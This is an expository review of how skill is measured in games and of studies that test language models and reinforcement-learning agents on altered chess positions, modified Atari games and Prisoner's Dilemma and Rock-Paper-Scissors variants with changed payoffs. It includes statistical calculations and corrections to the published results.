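The designer concedes that the game is solvable in theory but says a solution would not be a strategy. He argues that even a player who knew the value of every position would gain no reliable advantage, because the opponent could dismantle whatever that player built.

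This argument relies on a wrong idea of what a winning position is. A position is a win for White if White has a way of playing that wins against every possible reply, including every relocation and every capture. If Black could rescue the game by dismantling White's formation, the solution would not have classed the position as a win. White needs only a good answer to whatever Black does, even if the formation does not survive. A player with the full solution would never lose from a drawn position and would win whenever the opponent made a losing mistake.

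A strategy can work even in a game where a small change to the position reverses the outcome. In Nim, adding one counter turns any lost position into a won one, yet the exclusive-or rule still finds a winning move whenever one exists.

*Superposition Checkers* gives a better version of the designer's reply, describing the solution as a huge lookup table that nobody could compress. This could be true of some games. If no rule much shorter than the table could pick out good moves, neither people nor programs could play well until they were close enough to the end to calculate. But that would make the game extremely hard, not free of strategy, and the claim that the table can't be compressed would need evidence. Zhou and Riis's self-play program did no better than random on a large Nim board, so a researcher who knew only that result might have wrongly concluded that Nim was incompressible.

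McCormack admits in *Superposition Checkers* that he has no proof, and argues that he could not have one because it would show AI how to play the game well. But proofs about games often don't help players. Knowing that skill is irrelevant when each player must take exactly one counter doesn't help anyone win, and the proof that Arimaa is PSPACE-hard did not give any program a better move.

### The experiment on a smaller board

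The designer proposes to study a 3×3×3 version called Prisoners Three. People would play each other and AI programs on a website that recorded every game and gave the players Elo ratings. Researchers would look for approaches that players converged on and train AI systems on the recorded games. They would build a computer opponent by adapting an existing program for three-dimensional Connect Four that uses Monte Carlo tree search. The designer believes that board size hardly matters and that the 3×3×3 game would be as hard for AI as a 64×64×64 version.

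It should be possible to solve the smaller game outright. Each of its nine stacks holds between zero and three pieces of two colours, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks. The board therefore has at most 15^9, or about 38 billion, arrangements. Each player holds between zero and four prisoners, and either player may be next to move, so the total is at most

15^9 × 5 × 5 × 2 ≈ 1.9 × 10^12 positions.

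The number of pieces left in each player's supply follows from the board and the prisoners, so it doesn't add to the count. Two bits per position are enough to record a win, a loss or a draw, so the table would fit in about half a terabyte, or much less if it stored positions that are mirror images or rotations of each other only once. By the same count, the 4×4×4 game has about 4 × 10^25 positions, far too many to store.

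Such a table would test the designer's claim better than beginners' games on a website. Researchers could measure the share of positions in which the choice of move changes the result, and how often a program that looks two or three moves ahead finds the right move. The designer says that board size makes no difference, so he could not dismiss the results because they came from a small board.

### How to measure whether a game rewards skill

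For games too large to solve, researchers can test a program against copies of itself that search less deeply, and against random moves. The two players in each pair should move first equally often, so that a first-move advantage isn't mistaken for skill. If the copy that searches four moves ahead regularly beats the one that searches two, looking further ahead helps in that game. The method also works with simple strategies instead of search. *Skill Dominance Analysis of Two(Four)-player, Three(Five)-dice Variant of the Ludo Game* (2024) pits programs with different rule-based strategies against each other in two versions of Ludo and compares how often they win at several game lengths.

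A poor evaluation function can spoil this test. A Nim program that scored positions by the number of counters left might gain almost nothing from a deeper search until the search reached the end of the game, even though Nim has a perfect strategy. For a new game such as Prisoners Four, starting with positions close to the end would be safer, because the program can search every line to the finish and needs no evaluation function.

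Another approach is to measure how much the available moves differ in value. *I Solved British Square* (2020) gives the exact value of every opening in British Square, a small board game scored in points. With perfect play afterwards, four of the first player's 24 possible openings win by two points, 16 win by one and four tie. Choosing an opening at random gives an average margin of one point, half that of the best openings. But if only winning matters, 20 of the 24 openings are equally good.

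The article also suggests giving the second player a two-point bonus to remove the first player's advantage. The four best openings would then lead to a tie and the other 20 to a loss for the first player. The board and moves would stay the same, but the first player would have to choose much more carefully. How much a game rewards skill therefore depends partly on how points determine the result.

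A move's value under perfect play can also fail to show the skill in choosing it. In noughts and crosses, every opening move leads to a draw if both sides play perfectly, but some set more traps for a beginner. Researchers should therefore also measure how well moves do against ordinary opponents.

*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* uses self-play games under altered chess rules to examine the value of each piece and the variety of choices in strong play. Slashdot quotes a claim that this method, given only a variant's rules, can simulate decades of human experience in a day. The same analysis would suit Controlled Chaos Chess. If relocations cancelled every material advantage, a player who was a queen ahead would win no more often than one who was a pawn ahead. A difference near zero could also mean that the program had learned the game poorly, so the result would need checking against endings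 with exact solutions, such as king and queen against king.

Human ratings provide a third kind of evidence. The Elo formula can be turned round to give the rating lead d that corresponds to an expected score E:

d = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

A player who scores 75% against an opponent has odds of 3 to 1 and a lead of about 191 rating points. We can think of a game's depth as the number of these 191-point steps between a beginner and the best player. SHARP, for example, climbed more than three steps in Arimaa in two years. The designer of Controlled Chaos Chess predicts that its ratings would quickly converge once players had learned the opening traps. If the best player in a large pool scored only 55% against the weakest, the pool would span about 35 points, less than a fifth of one step.

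Such a narrow spread of ratings would be convincing only after people had played seriously for a long time. When a game is new, ratings may be close together because nobody has found the good strategies yet. Frequent draws also narrow the spread, as they do among adults playing noughts and crosses.

### How many games a comparison needs

Small differences in skill take many games to detect. Suppose a program with a deep search really wins 55% of its games against one with a shallow search, and no game is drawn. Researchers want to tell this from 50%. They usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. Statisticians call this 80% chance the power of the test. The number of games needed is approximately

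n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the true share of wins, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05. Their ratio is about 28, which gives roughly 780 games.

| True share of wins | Elo lead | Decisive games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | about 30 |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 |
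| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 52% | 14 | about 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 | about 19,600 |

Thirty games are therefore enough to detect a difference of one full step, but usually too few to detect a 55% advantage. Programs can play thousands of games overnight, whereas a website relying on human volunteers might need months to collect enough games between players of known strength.

A small advantage in one game can still matter over many. A player who wins 55% of single games will win about 84% of 101-game matches. Games with a lot of luck can therefore rank players if they play enough games.

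### Why equal scores do not prove that skill is absent

If two programs play 100 games of Prisoners Four and win 50 each, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the stronger one might have a true win rate of up to 60%, a lead of 70 Elo points. With an even score after 780 games, the margin shrinks to about 3.5 points, which would be fair evidence that these two programs are within about 25 Elo points of each other.

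An even score between two players would tell us much less about the game. Two copies of Zhou and Riis's program would probably split their games on the seven-heap Nim board, even though the short exclusive-or program could beat both. Two perfect players would also score equally at noughts and crosses, because they would always draw. Comparing many kinds of player makes it less likely that researchers have missed a better method, but can't rule one out. Researchers can prove that a game involves some skill by finding a single player who reliably beats random moves, but to prove that it involves none, they have to show from the rules that the choice of moves doesn't matter.

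A game that truly involved no skill would still produce a ranking. If 20 players each played 100 decisive games, each effectively a coin toss, the luckiest would typically win about 59, which looks like a lead of more than 60 Elo points over the average player. If they all played another 100 games, that player would be no more likely than anyone else to finish first. More games would bring the ratings closer together, because everyone's expected score is 50%.

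In a game without skill, a program that scored 50% against the best human would have neither matched that person's ability nor fallen short of it, since a random player would score the same. The designer accepts that humans cannot form lasting strategies in Prisoners Four either. He thinks people would at least notice this and stop trying, whereas current AI systems would go on planning. He reports no test of that, although Collins and colleagues have studied how language models judge which games are worth playing. If planning really gained nothing, it would not lower a player's score either, so scores could not distinguish players who had noticed from those who had not. The designer's conclusions about AI safety require a game in which AI systems do worse than some other player could, which is impossible in a game without skill.

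## Chess and Atari games with changed positions or rules

Chess engines are strong enough to score a move in almost any position, so experimenters can change the board or the rules and measure how much worse a player gets. If a model plays well only because it has seen similar positions, its play should get worse as the positions become less familiar. Studies since 2023 have mostly found such a decline. Its size depends on the system, how far the game departs from ordinary chess, and how much the model can reason before answering.

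### Swapped knights and bishops

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu et al., 2023) tested whether language models could tell if four-move chess openings were legal, then repeated the test with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. A model that relies on memorised openings would still accept knight to f3, one of the most common first moves in standard chess. That move is illegal in the altered game, where a white knight starting on f1 can move only to e3 or g3 because its own pawns occupy d2 and h2.

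A model might also fail because it had missed the change in the instructions, so Wu and colleagues separately asked the models where the knights and bishops started. Chess was one of 11 tasks they altered. In others, models added numbers in base 9 or read programs in a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 and three other models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

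They noted that this conclusion holds only if the altered task is as easy as the original. Swapping knights and bishops nearly meets this condition, because the pieces move as before and the model only has to check legality. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) disputed how general the finding was. Their paper, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, reported that language models could solve letter-string analogies even with a scrambled alphabet, a test that critics had said the models failed.

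### Positions sorted by familiarity

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules of chess and changed only the positions. They could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they used a database of 2.7 million games between strong players as a guide to what the models had probably seen. They collected 500 positions of each of three kinds:

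- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in the database and came from well-known openings.
- Intermediate positions arose after ten random legal moves by each side. None was in the database, but most of the pieces were still on the board and the pawns looked roughly normal.
- Unfamiliar positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered over random squares. Many could never arise in a real game.

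The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Pleiss and colleagues scored the answers by centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn, and the loss is the amount by which a move worsens the player's position according to an engine, in this case Stockfish:

loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000)

If White is 50 centipawns ahead and plays a move that leaves White 250 behind, the loss is 300, about the value of a knight or bishop. A loss below 10 means the move was practically as good as the engine's choice, and a loss well above 100 means a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as allowing checkmate.

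There were two baselines. One player chose legal moves at random. The other was the neural engine Leela Chess Zero, with two seconds per move. Leela's average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three kinds of position, and it never made an illegal move. Language models did much worse away from familiar positions:

| Positions | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves |
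|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 34.8 | 2.2% | 14.0 | 0.2% |
| Intermediate | 434.1 | 17.0% | 207.2 | 8.2% |
| Unfamiliar | 829.7 | 72.0% | 728.6 | 51.6% |

In this comparison between companies, Pleiss and colleagues used each model's lowest reasoning setting to keep the amount of computation roughly similar. The models therefore had to answer with little or no working-out, so the comparison mainly shows how good their first guesses are and is a weak test of strategic reasoning.

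Claude's illegal-move rate of 72.0% also includes many unfinished answers. Its programming interface requires a length limit, which Pleiss and colleagues set at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), ample for a move and the three sentences of explanation they allowed. In 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions, Claude ignored the required format and discussed the position in prose until it reached the limit. These unfinished answers account for about 197 of its 360 illegal moves. On the other 300 positions, its illegal-move rate is 54.3%. Those positions may have been easier, so 54.3% is not a reliable estimate of its rate without the limit.

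OpenAI's models showed the same pattern. At the lowest settings, GPT-3.5 gave illegal moves in 74.7% of all positions, GPT-4o in 41.5% and GPT-5 in 33.8%. Because the random player cannot make an illegal move, it beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on every kind of position and GPT-5 on all but familiar ones. When Pleiss and colleagues left out the illegal moves, GPT-5's loss in familiar positions was 26.2, about a quarter of the random player's, but none of the three models did better than random in unfamiliar positions. The comparison in unfamiliar positions is uneven, because GPT-5 found a legal move in only about a third of them, while the random player's average covers them all.

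### What more reasoning changed

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss was 11.72 in familiar positions and 298.81 in unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues compare the second figure to giving away a knight or bishop on every move. But penalties for illegal moves make up much of it. The models also gave each move by its start and target squares, and the results for that notation separate illegal moves from bad ones:

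| Positions | Minimal reasoning: illegal moves | Minimal reasoning: average loss of legal moves | Moderate reasoning: illegal moves | Moderate reasoning: average loss of legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3.0% | 26.3 | 0% | 9.3 |
| Intermediate | 21.0% | 292.1 | 0% | 69.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 65.0% | 537.2 | 12.4% | 185.8 |

Illegal moves, which made up 12.4% of the total, contribute 124 points to the overall average of 287 in this notation. The legal moves were still poor, but they lost the equivalent of less than two pawns on average, compared with nearly three for all moves.

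Pleiss and colleagues argue that reasoning primarily amplifies memorization. They point out that GPT-5's centipawn loss was about 16 times as high in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and 25 times as high with moderate reasoning. But the difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287. The ratio grew because the loss fell by a larger proportion in familiar positions than in unfamiliar ones.

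They also argue that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions but only 3.8% in unfamiliar ones. These figures are the total percentage reduction divided by the number of tokens, in thousands. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per unfamiliar one. Since no loss can fall by more than 100%, even perfect play in unfamiliar positions would have reduced it by only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. The figures do show that reducing the loss takes more reasoning in unfamiliar positions, which isn't surprising, since the model cannot recognise them.

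The finding that progress between generations is slowing has a similar problem. The loss in unfamiliar positions fell by only 5.7% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but this compares GPT-4o with GPT-5 with its reasoning almost switched off. With moderate reasoning, the loss fell by about two thirds.

GPT-5 can also reason for longer than it did at the moderate setting. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested leading reasoning models at full effort on variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The closest evidence comes from ordinary chess puzzles. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 68% and 100% in each of 14 puzzle categories, and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 68% and 92%.

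In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models of February 2026 play full games at their providers' default settings. The models nearly always chose the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers added a second contest that began from 20 different openings. The ranking hardly changed. These were 20 of the most popular openings on the chess website Lichess, so the second contest tested whether the models knew more than one opening but not whether they could play without familiar ones. Illegal moves became more frequent later in the games. This may be because late positions are less likely to have occurred before, but they can also be harder, and the model has a longer list of moves to follow.

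### A network that kept to the rules

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own network, so they knew exactly which positions it had learned from. The network had 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained to copy Stockfish's move in more than 500 million positions. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece.

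The network chose its moves without searching ahead and was not restricted to legal moves. It still made a legal move in all the ordinary test positions and in about 97% of positions of the kinds removed from training. It fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with the removed kinds of position, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles, so it had clearly learned more than a set of memorized positions.

Mészáros and colleagues then entered it in tournaments with five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. The remaining variant was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde, so the opponents were versions of a related engine. The network finished last, although about 96% of its moves were legal. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The text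 gives 76 wins as Black, but the table of results shows that 76 is the total for both colours.)

When the network played Black in Horde, its opponent had no king to checkmate, which made much of what it had learned about winning useless. Mészáros and colleagues saw the network still capture pieces, which helps in both Horde and standard chess. It adapted better to Chess960, which has the same goal and nearly all the same rules as standard chess.

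The network also played on Lichess against people and other programs. It was rated above 48.5% of players in fast standard chess, 42.9% in Chess960 and 8.4% in Horde. Its decline in Chess960 was therefore much smaller against these opponents than against Stockfish. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and lose that help when the pieces start elsewhere, whereas Stockfish searches for a good move in either game. If they are right, Chess960 affects the network much as it affects human players.

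### A small model that solves puzzles

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, asked how much chess a model needs to know to score well on puzzles. Tang trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model, on 13.3 million puzzle positions, each paired with its best move. On 300 new checkmate puzzles, KinGPT chose a correct move in 81.7% of positions. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model whose training included games, puzzles and chess websites, did so in 27.9%.

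Tang trained another version of KinGPT on positions from games that Stockfish had played against weaker versions of itself. This version chose a correct move in only 2.2% of the puzzle positions and a legal one in 28.3%. He concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high puzzle scores of chess-trained language models.

The contrast between Tang's two versions is limited evidence because the version trained on games had only 54,681 positions, about 1/244 as many as the puzzle version, and a twentieth of the training. It may have failed because it had too few examples to learn how the pieces move. Tang also never tested KinGPT on altered rules. His comparison with ChessGPT is better evidence. It shows that a small model can get a high puzzle score by training on puzzles alone, so a high score doesn't prove that a larger model understands chess more broadly.

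### How the results fit together

Pleiss and colleagues tested general-purpose models, whose training data included chess among many other subjects. Mészáros and colleagues' network was trained only on chess, and its data included millions of moves by each kind of piece, from all over the board. That probably explains why it made so few illegal moves in unusual positions.

The unusual positions that Mészáros and colleagues used were also less strange. A board with three queens usually comes from late in a real game, so most of it looks normal. Their closest test to scattered pieces used boards with a few white rooks and up to 15 white knights. On these boards, 90.2% of the network's moves were legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice. White probably has many ways to win with so many pieces, so the low match rate may make the network's play look worse than it was.

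Knowing which moves are legal is also different from knowing which are good. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 could identify a piece and list its legal moves almost without error. Yet none of the 13 models they tested could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players, even though most of the models were given a list of the legal moves. The network of Mészáros and colleagues had likewise learned the rules well enough to use them in Horde, but it still mostly followed a strategy for standard chess. Studies of chess therefore need to be sorted by the stage of reasoning they examine, as in the survey by Ciancarini and Pareschi.

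### Unfamiliar positions may also be harder

A player who does worse in an unfamiliar position may lack memorised patterns for it, or the position may simply be harder. The unfamiliar positions in the study by Pleiss and colleagues differed from the familiar ones in several other ways. The player to move was in check in 54.0% of them, compared with 0.4% of familiar positions and 3.4% of intermediate ones. A player in check must move the king, capture the attacking piece or block its path, which rules out most otherwise legal moves.

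Checks account for much of the rise in illegal moves on unfamiliar boards. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on these boards came in positions with a check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of unfamiliar positions when in check and in about 0.9% of the rest. Some of the rise remains in positions without check. GPT-4o's illegal-move rate in these positions, for example, rose from 32.7% on intermediate boards to 51.7% on unfamiliar ones.

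Pleiss and colleagues reply that the rules are the same in every position, so anyone who knows them can test a move step by step. A strange position should therefore make a player slower but no less accurate. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in which novices and experts had to detect checks in an unfamiliar notation. Both groups took longer but made errors less than 1% of the time. This is a good argument for treating illegal moves as a failure to apply the rules. But the experiment used a simplified task, whereas the models had to reconstruct a crowded board from a string of letters and digits before testing a move. Tokenizers may also split the strings for strange boards into unusual fragments.

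The argument doesn't extend to the quality of legal moves. In an opening, many legal moves barely weaken a player's position. When pieces stand on random squares, several may be under attack at once, and a single careless move can lose a queen. Dividing a model's loss by the random player's corrects for part of this difference. Leela's loss was about 14 times as high for the hardest kind of position as for the easiest, but that gap may partly reflect unfamiliarity, because Leela learned from its own games, which probably also included positions like the familiar ones far more often than scattered pieces. An engine with a short search and a simple fixed evaluation would give a cleaner measure of difficulty, because it doesn't learn from earlier games.

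The study had no human baseline for comparison. Chess players also remember common groups of pieces, and Pleiss and colleagues accept that people might choose worse moves on the scattered boards too. They propose a human trial and tests with rare positions matched for material and number of legal moves. They also suggest giving models the complete list of legal moves, which would separate failures to apply the rules from poor choices among legal moves.

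### Making Atari games easier

Experimenters don't need to match the original game's difficulty if they make the altered game easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) simplified Atari games in this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to raise their score. Each agent had trained on one game for 200 million frames, more than 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second.

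The games' source code is not public, so Blüml and colleagues wrote HackAtari, a tool that changes values in the console's memory during play. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height by watching the paddle. HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory to detect when the ball is travelling towards the agent. During that time, it keeps the opponent's paddle still by repeatedly resetting its height to the previous value. The agent can still see the ball, which is all it needs to return it, but an agent that has learned to watch the opponent misses.

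Other changes make the games easier in more obvious ways. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road full of traffic, and one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, one variation removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player. An agent that had learned to look for gaps between cars could cross the road with the cars stopped, as a person could, but one that had instead learned when to step forward in the usual traffic might fail.

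The main test covered 17 games and about 30 variations. Every type of agent did much worse on the variations overall. A system called SCoBots, which works from a list of objects instead of raw pixels, had the smallest drop, about 20%. But one type of agent, IMPALA, still scored above expert humans on average after the changes.

Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 players to check whether the altered games were harder for people. Each player practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. The players performed as well as before in many of the variations and adapted far better than the agents did. When people do as well on a variation as on the original but an agent does much worse, greater difficulty is not a convincing explanation for the agent's drop. Pleiss and colleagues did not include this check in their chess study.

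The comparison with people has weaknesses. For the human study, Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most agents had already done badly. The study therefore shows that agents fail at some easy changes, but not how often easy changes make them fail. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents could not learn any further. And not every variation simplifies the game. One replaces the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which could make the game harder for a player who had learned the original layout.

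The results also come from agents that had practised only one version of one game. Language models may behave differently, though there is some evidence that they have similar trouble. According to Mészáros and colleagues, Malek and colleagues (2025) found that leading language models often failed on simplified versions of tasks they otherwise did well. A chess experiment could apply the same idea by asking for checkmate in one move on boards with scattered pieces and checkmate in three on familiar boards. If a model found the longer mates but missed the shorter ones, and people did the opposite, difficulty could not explain the result.

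Smaller games make it easier to keep difficulty constant. For example, changing only the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves each player with the same two choices.

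## Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors with changed payoffs

A small payoff table fully describes the Prisoner's Dilemma or Rock-Paper-Scissors, so anyone can work out the best play under both the original and changed payoffs. But both games are so well known that a language model may repeat the standard answer without using the table.

### Two changed numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's points in the usual game and in an altered version. The same payoffs apply to the other player.

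| Player's choice | Usual game, other cooperates | Usual game, other defects | Altered game, other cooperates | Altered game, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 6 points instead of 4 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. Yet two players who defect get 2 points each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

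The altered game lowers the payoffs for defecting from 6 to 3 and from 2 to 0. Cooperating now earns 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects, so cooperation is dominant. A player who defects because it remembers that rational players do so scores 0 against a copy of itself. But a player who always cooperates gets the altered game right without reading the payoffs, so experimenters need to test both games. Among players who want as many points as possible from a single round, only one who reads the payoffs will defect in the first game and cooperate in the second.

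Repeating the game changes the calculation, because players can punish defection later. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that the other player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. In the usual game, always cooperating earns 4/(1 − δ) on average, while always defecting earns 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (6 − 4) / (6 − 2) = 1/2.

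A selfish player may cooperate in a long game. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tells its models the continuation probability every round so that they can take it into account. But if both players know which round is the last, backward induction favours defecting in every round. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) accepts that defection can be optimal in such cases, so it is hard to count defection as a mistake.

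### A bigger prize for rock

In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, the winner gains a point and the loser loses one. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, since an opponent could exploit any other mixture. Now suppose that a win by rock is worth 3 points and other wins are still worth 1, with the loser again losing what the winner gains. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the moves earn on average:

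- rock: 3s − p
- paper: r − s
- scissors: p − 3r

At the equilibrium, all three moves must have the same expected payoff, or the player would drop the worst one. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so that payoff is zero. Setting each move's payoff to zero gives r = s and p = 3r, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the equilibrium is rock 1/5, paper 3/5 and scissors 1/5. Rock then earns 3 × 1/5 − 3/5 = 0, paper earns 1/5 − 1/5 = 0, and scissors earns 3/5 − 3 × 1/5 = 0.

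The larger prize for winning with rock makes rock rarer and paper more frequent, because paper beats an opponent who plays rock to win the prize. A player who still plays each move a third of the time loses an average of 2/3 of a point per round to someone who always plays rock. A player who misreads the table and plays rock 3/5 of the time, with 1/5 for each other move, loses an average of 2/5 of a point per round to someone who always plays paper. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), six language models played a milder version in which a win with rock was worth twice as much as any other win. The equilibrium in that version is to play rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4.

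### New labels and new payoffs

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made changes of this kind to both games. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Claude 3.7 and 4 also played in a thinking mode, in which they reason before answering. The usual Prisoner's Dilemma had the payoffs given above, and there were three altered versions:

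- New labels replaced C and D with S and H, for stag and hare, and kept the payoffs.
- New payoffs kept C and D but paid 6 each for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting against a cooperator.
- The third version made both changes.

The new payoffs are those of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Neither choice is dominant. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and defecting is safer for a player who doubts that the other will cooperate.

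Each model played 16 rounds against copies of itself and against four simple programs. One program played an equilibrium strategy, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means always defecting. Another repeated a fixed pattern, and the other two soon settled on defection under the usual payoffs. Georgousis and colleagues recorded total points, the share of cooperative moves, the round by which the model had worked out its opponent's strategy, points relative to the amount of text generated, and the share of invalid answers, which was tiny. They also varied the prompts, asking for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning or several perspectives. They capped answers at 50 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning.

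The published results for new labels and for both changes appear to be swapped. Under new labels, copies of the same model are listed as earning 96 points each, or 6 per round, but mutual cooperation under the usual payoffs earns only 4 per round. The following table swaps the results back and gives average points against a copy when both answered immediately.

| | Usual game | New labels | New payoffs | Both changes |
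|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Both always defect | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 4 | 49.4 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude 4, thinking | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 96.0 |

Changing the labels does not change the incentives, so any change in play is a reaction to the names. Mistral's score fell, and it fell further against a copy of itself told to reason step by step, from 59.6 to 39.2. Most other models' scores hardly changed. Claude 4 with thinking turned off lost about nine points, but its results varied by more than that from game to game.

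Changing the payoffs tests whether a model keeps its old strategy when the best move has changed. Georgousis and colleagues conclude that the models scoring 96 had adapted to the new incentives, but those models had already cooperated in every round of the usual game and would have scored 96 without reading the new payoffs. Claude 4 in thinking mode provides better evidence of adaptation, because it defected throughout the usual game but scored 68 under the new payoffs, which takes a good deal of cooperation. DeepSeek R1 barely changed its play. It may have missed the new incentives or preferred the safer choice. Results from a Stag Hunt can't distinguish these explanations, but results from a game with payoffs that made cooperation dominant would have.

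Georgousis and colleagues expected the combined change to be the hardest, but in the corrected figures, Mistral and the thinking version of Claude 4 did better with both changes than with new payoffs alone. The combination is the textbook Stag Hunt with its usual initials, and the models may have recognised it. The scores varied too much between games to be sure.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the new labels reversed the cycle, so that rock beat paper, and Mistral and DeepSeek R1 became slower to work out how their opponents were playing. The new payoffs made paper's win over rock worth 3, which by the earlier calculation puts the equilibrium at 3/5 scissors and 1/5 each for rock and paper. Many models still played each move about a third of the time, which suggests that they were using the strategy they remembered from the standard game. Their near-zero scores are not evidence of this, because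 two perfect players would also average zero. Georgousis and colleagues count a shift towards paper, the move with the higher payoff, as adaptation. Favouring paper is right against an opponent who plays each move equally often, but it is wrong at the equilibrium, which favours scissors.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, matches against the program that plays the equilibrium mixture can't measure skill, because every move earns zero on average against it. The same is probably true of the Stag Hunt with C and D labels. In that game's mixed equilibrium, a player cooperates a third of the time, and any strategy would average 42.7 against such an opponent. The average score against the equilibrium program was 42.6. Low scores against this program therefore shouldn't count against the models.

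### All 144 two-by-two games

*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers every type of game in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 payoff tables. Swapping the rows or the columns doesn't change the game, so 144 types remain, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Knowing the standard answers to a few famous games helps little with the rest.

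The models had to name every equilibrium in which neither player randomises, or say there was none. GPT-4o was completely right 52% of the time when it answered directly and 80% when it reasoned first. Among models added in a later revision, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93% with direct answers, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored about 99%. GPT-4o had the most trouble with games that have no such equilibrium. Even with reasoning, it got only 35% of these right, because it tended to name equilibria that did not exist.

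Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o turn each table into five stories about subjects such as business and law, and people checked the results. o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower on the stories, although the incentives were the same. By 2025, the best reasoning models could find the equilibria in a plain table almost perfectly, but some still made mistakes when they had to extract the table from a story. TMGBench only tests whether a model can solve a game, so a model could score 99% and still cooperate when playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

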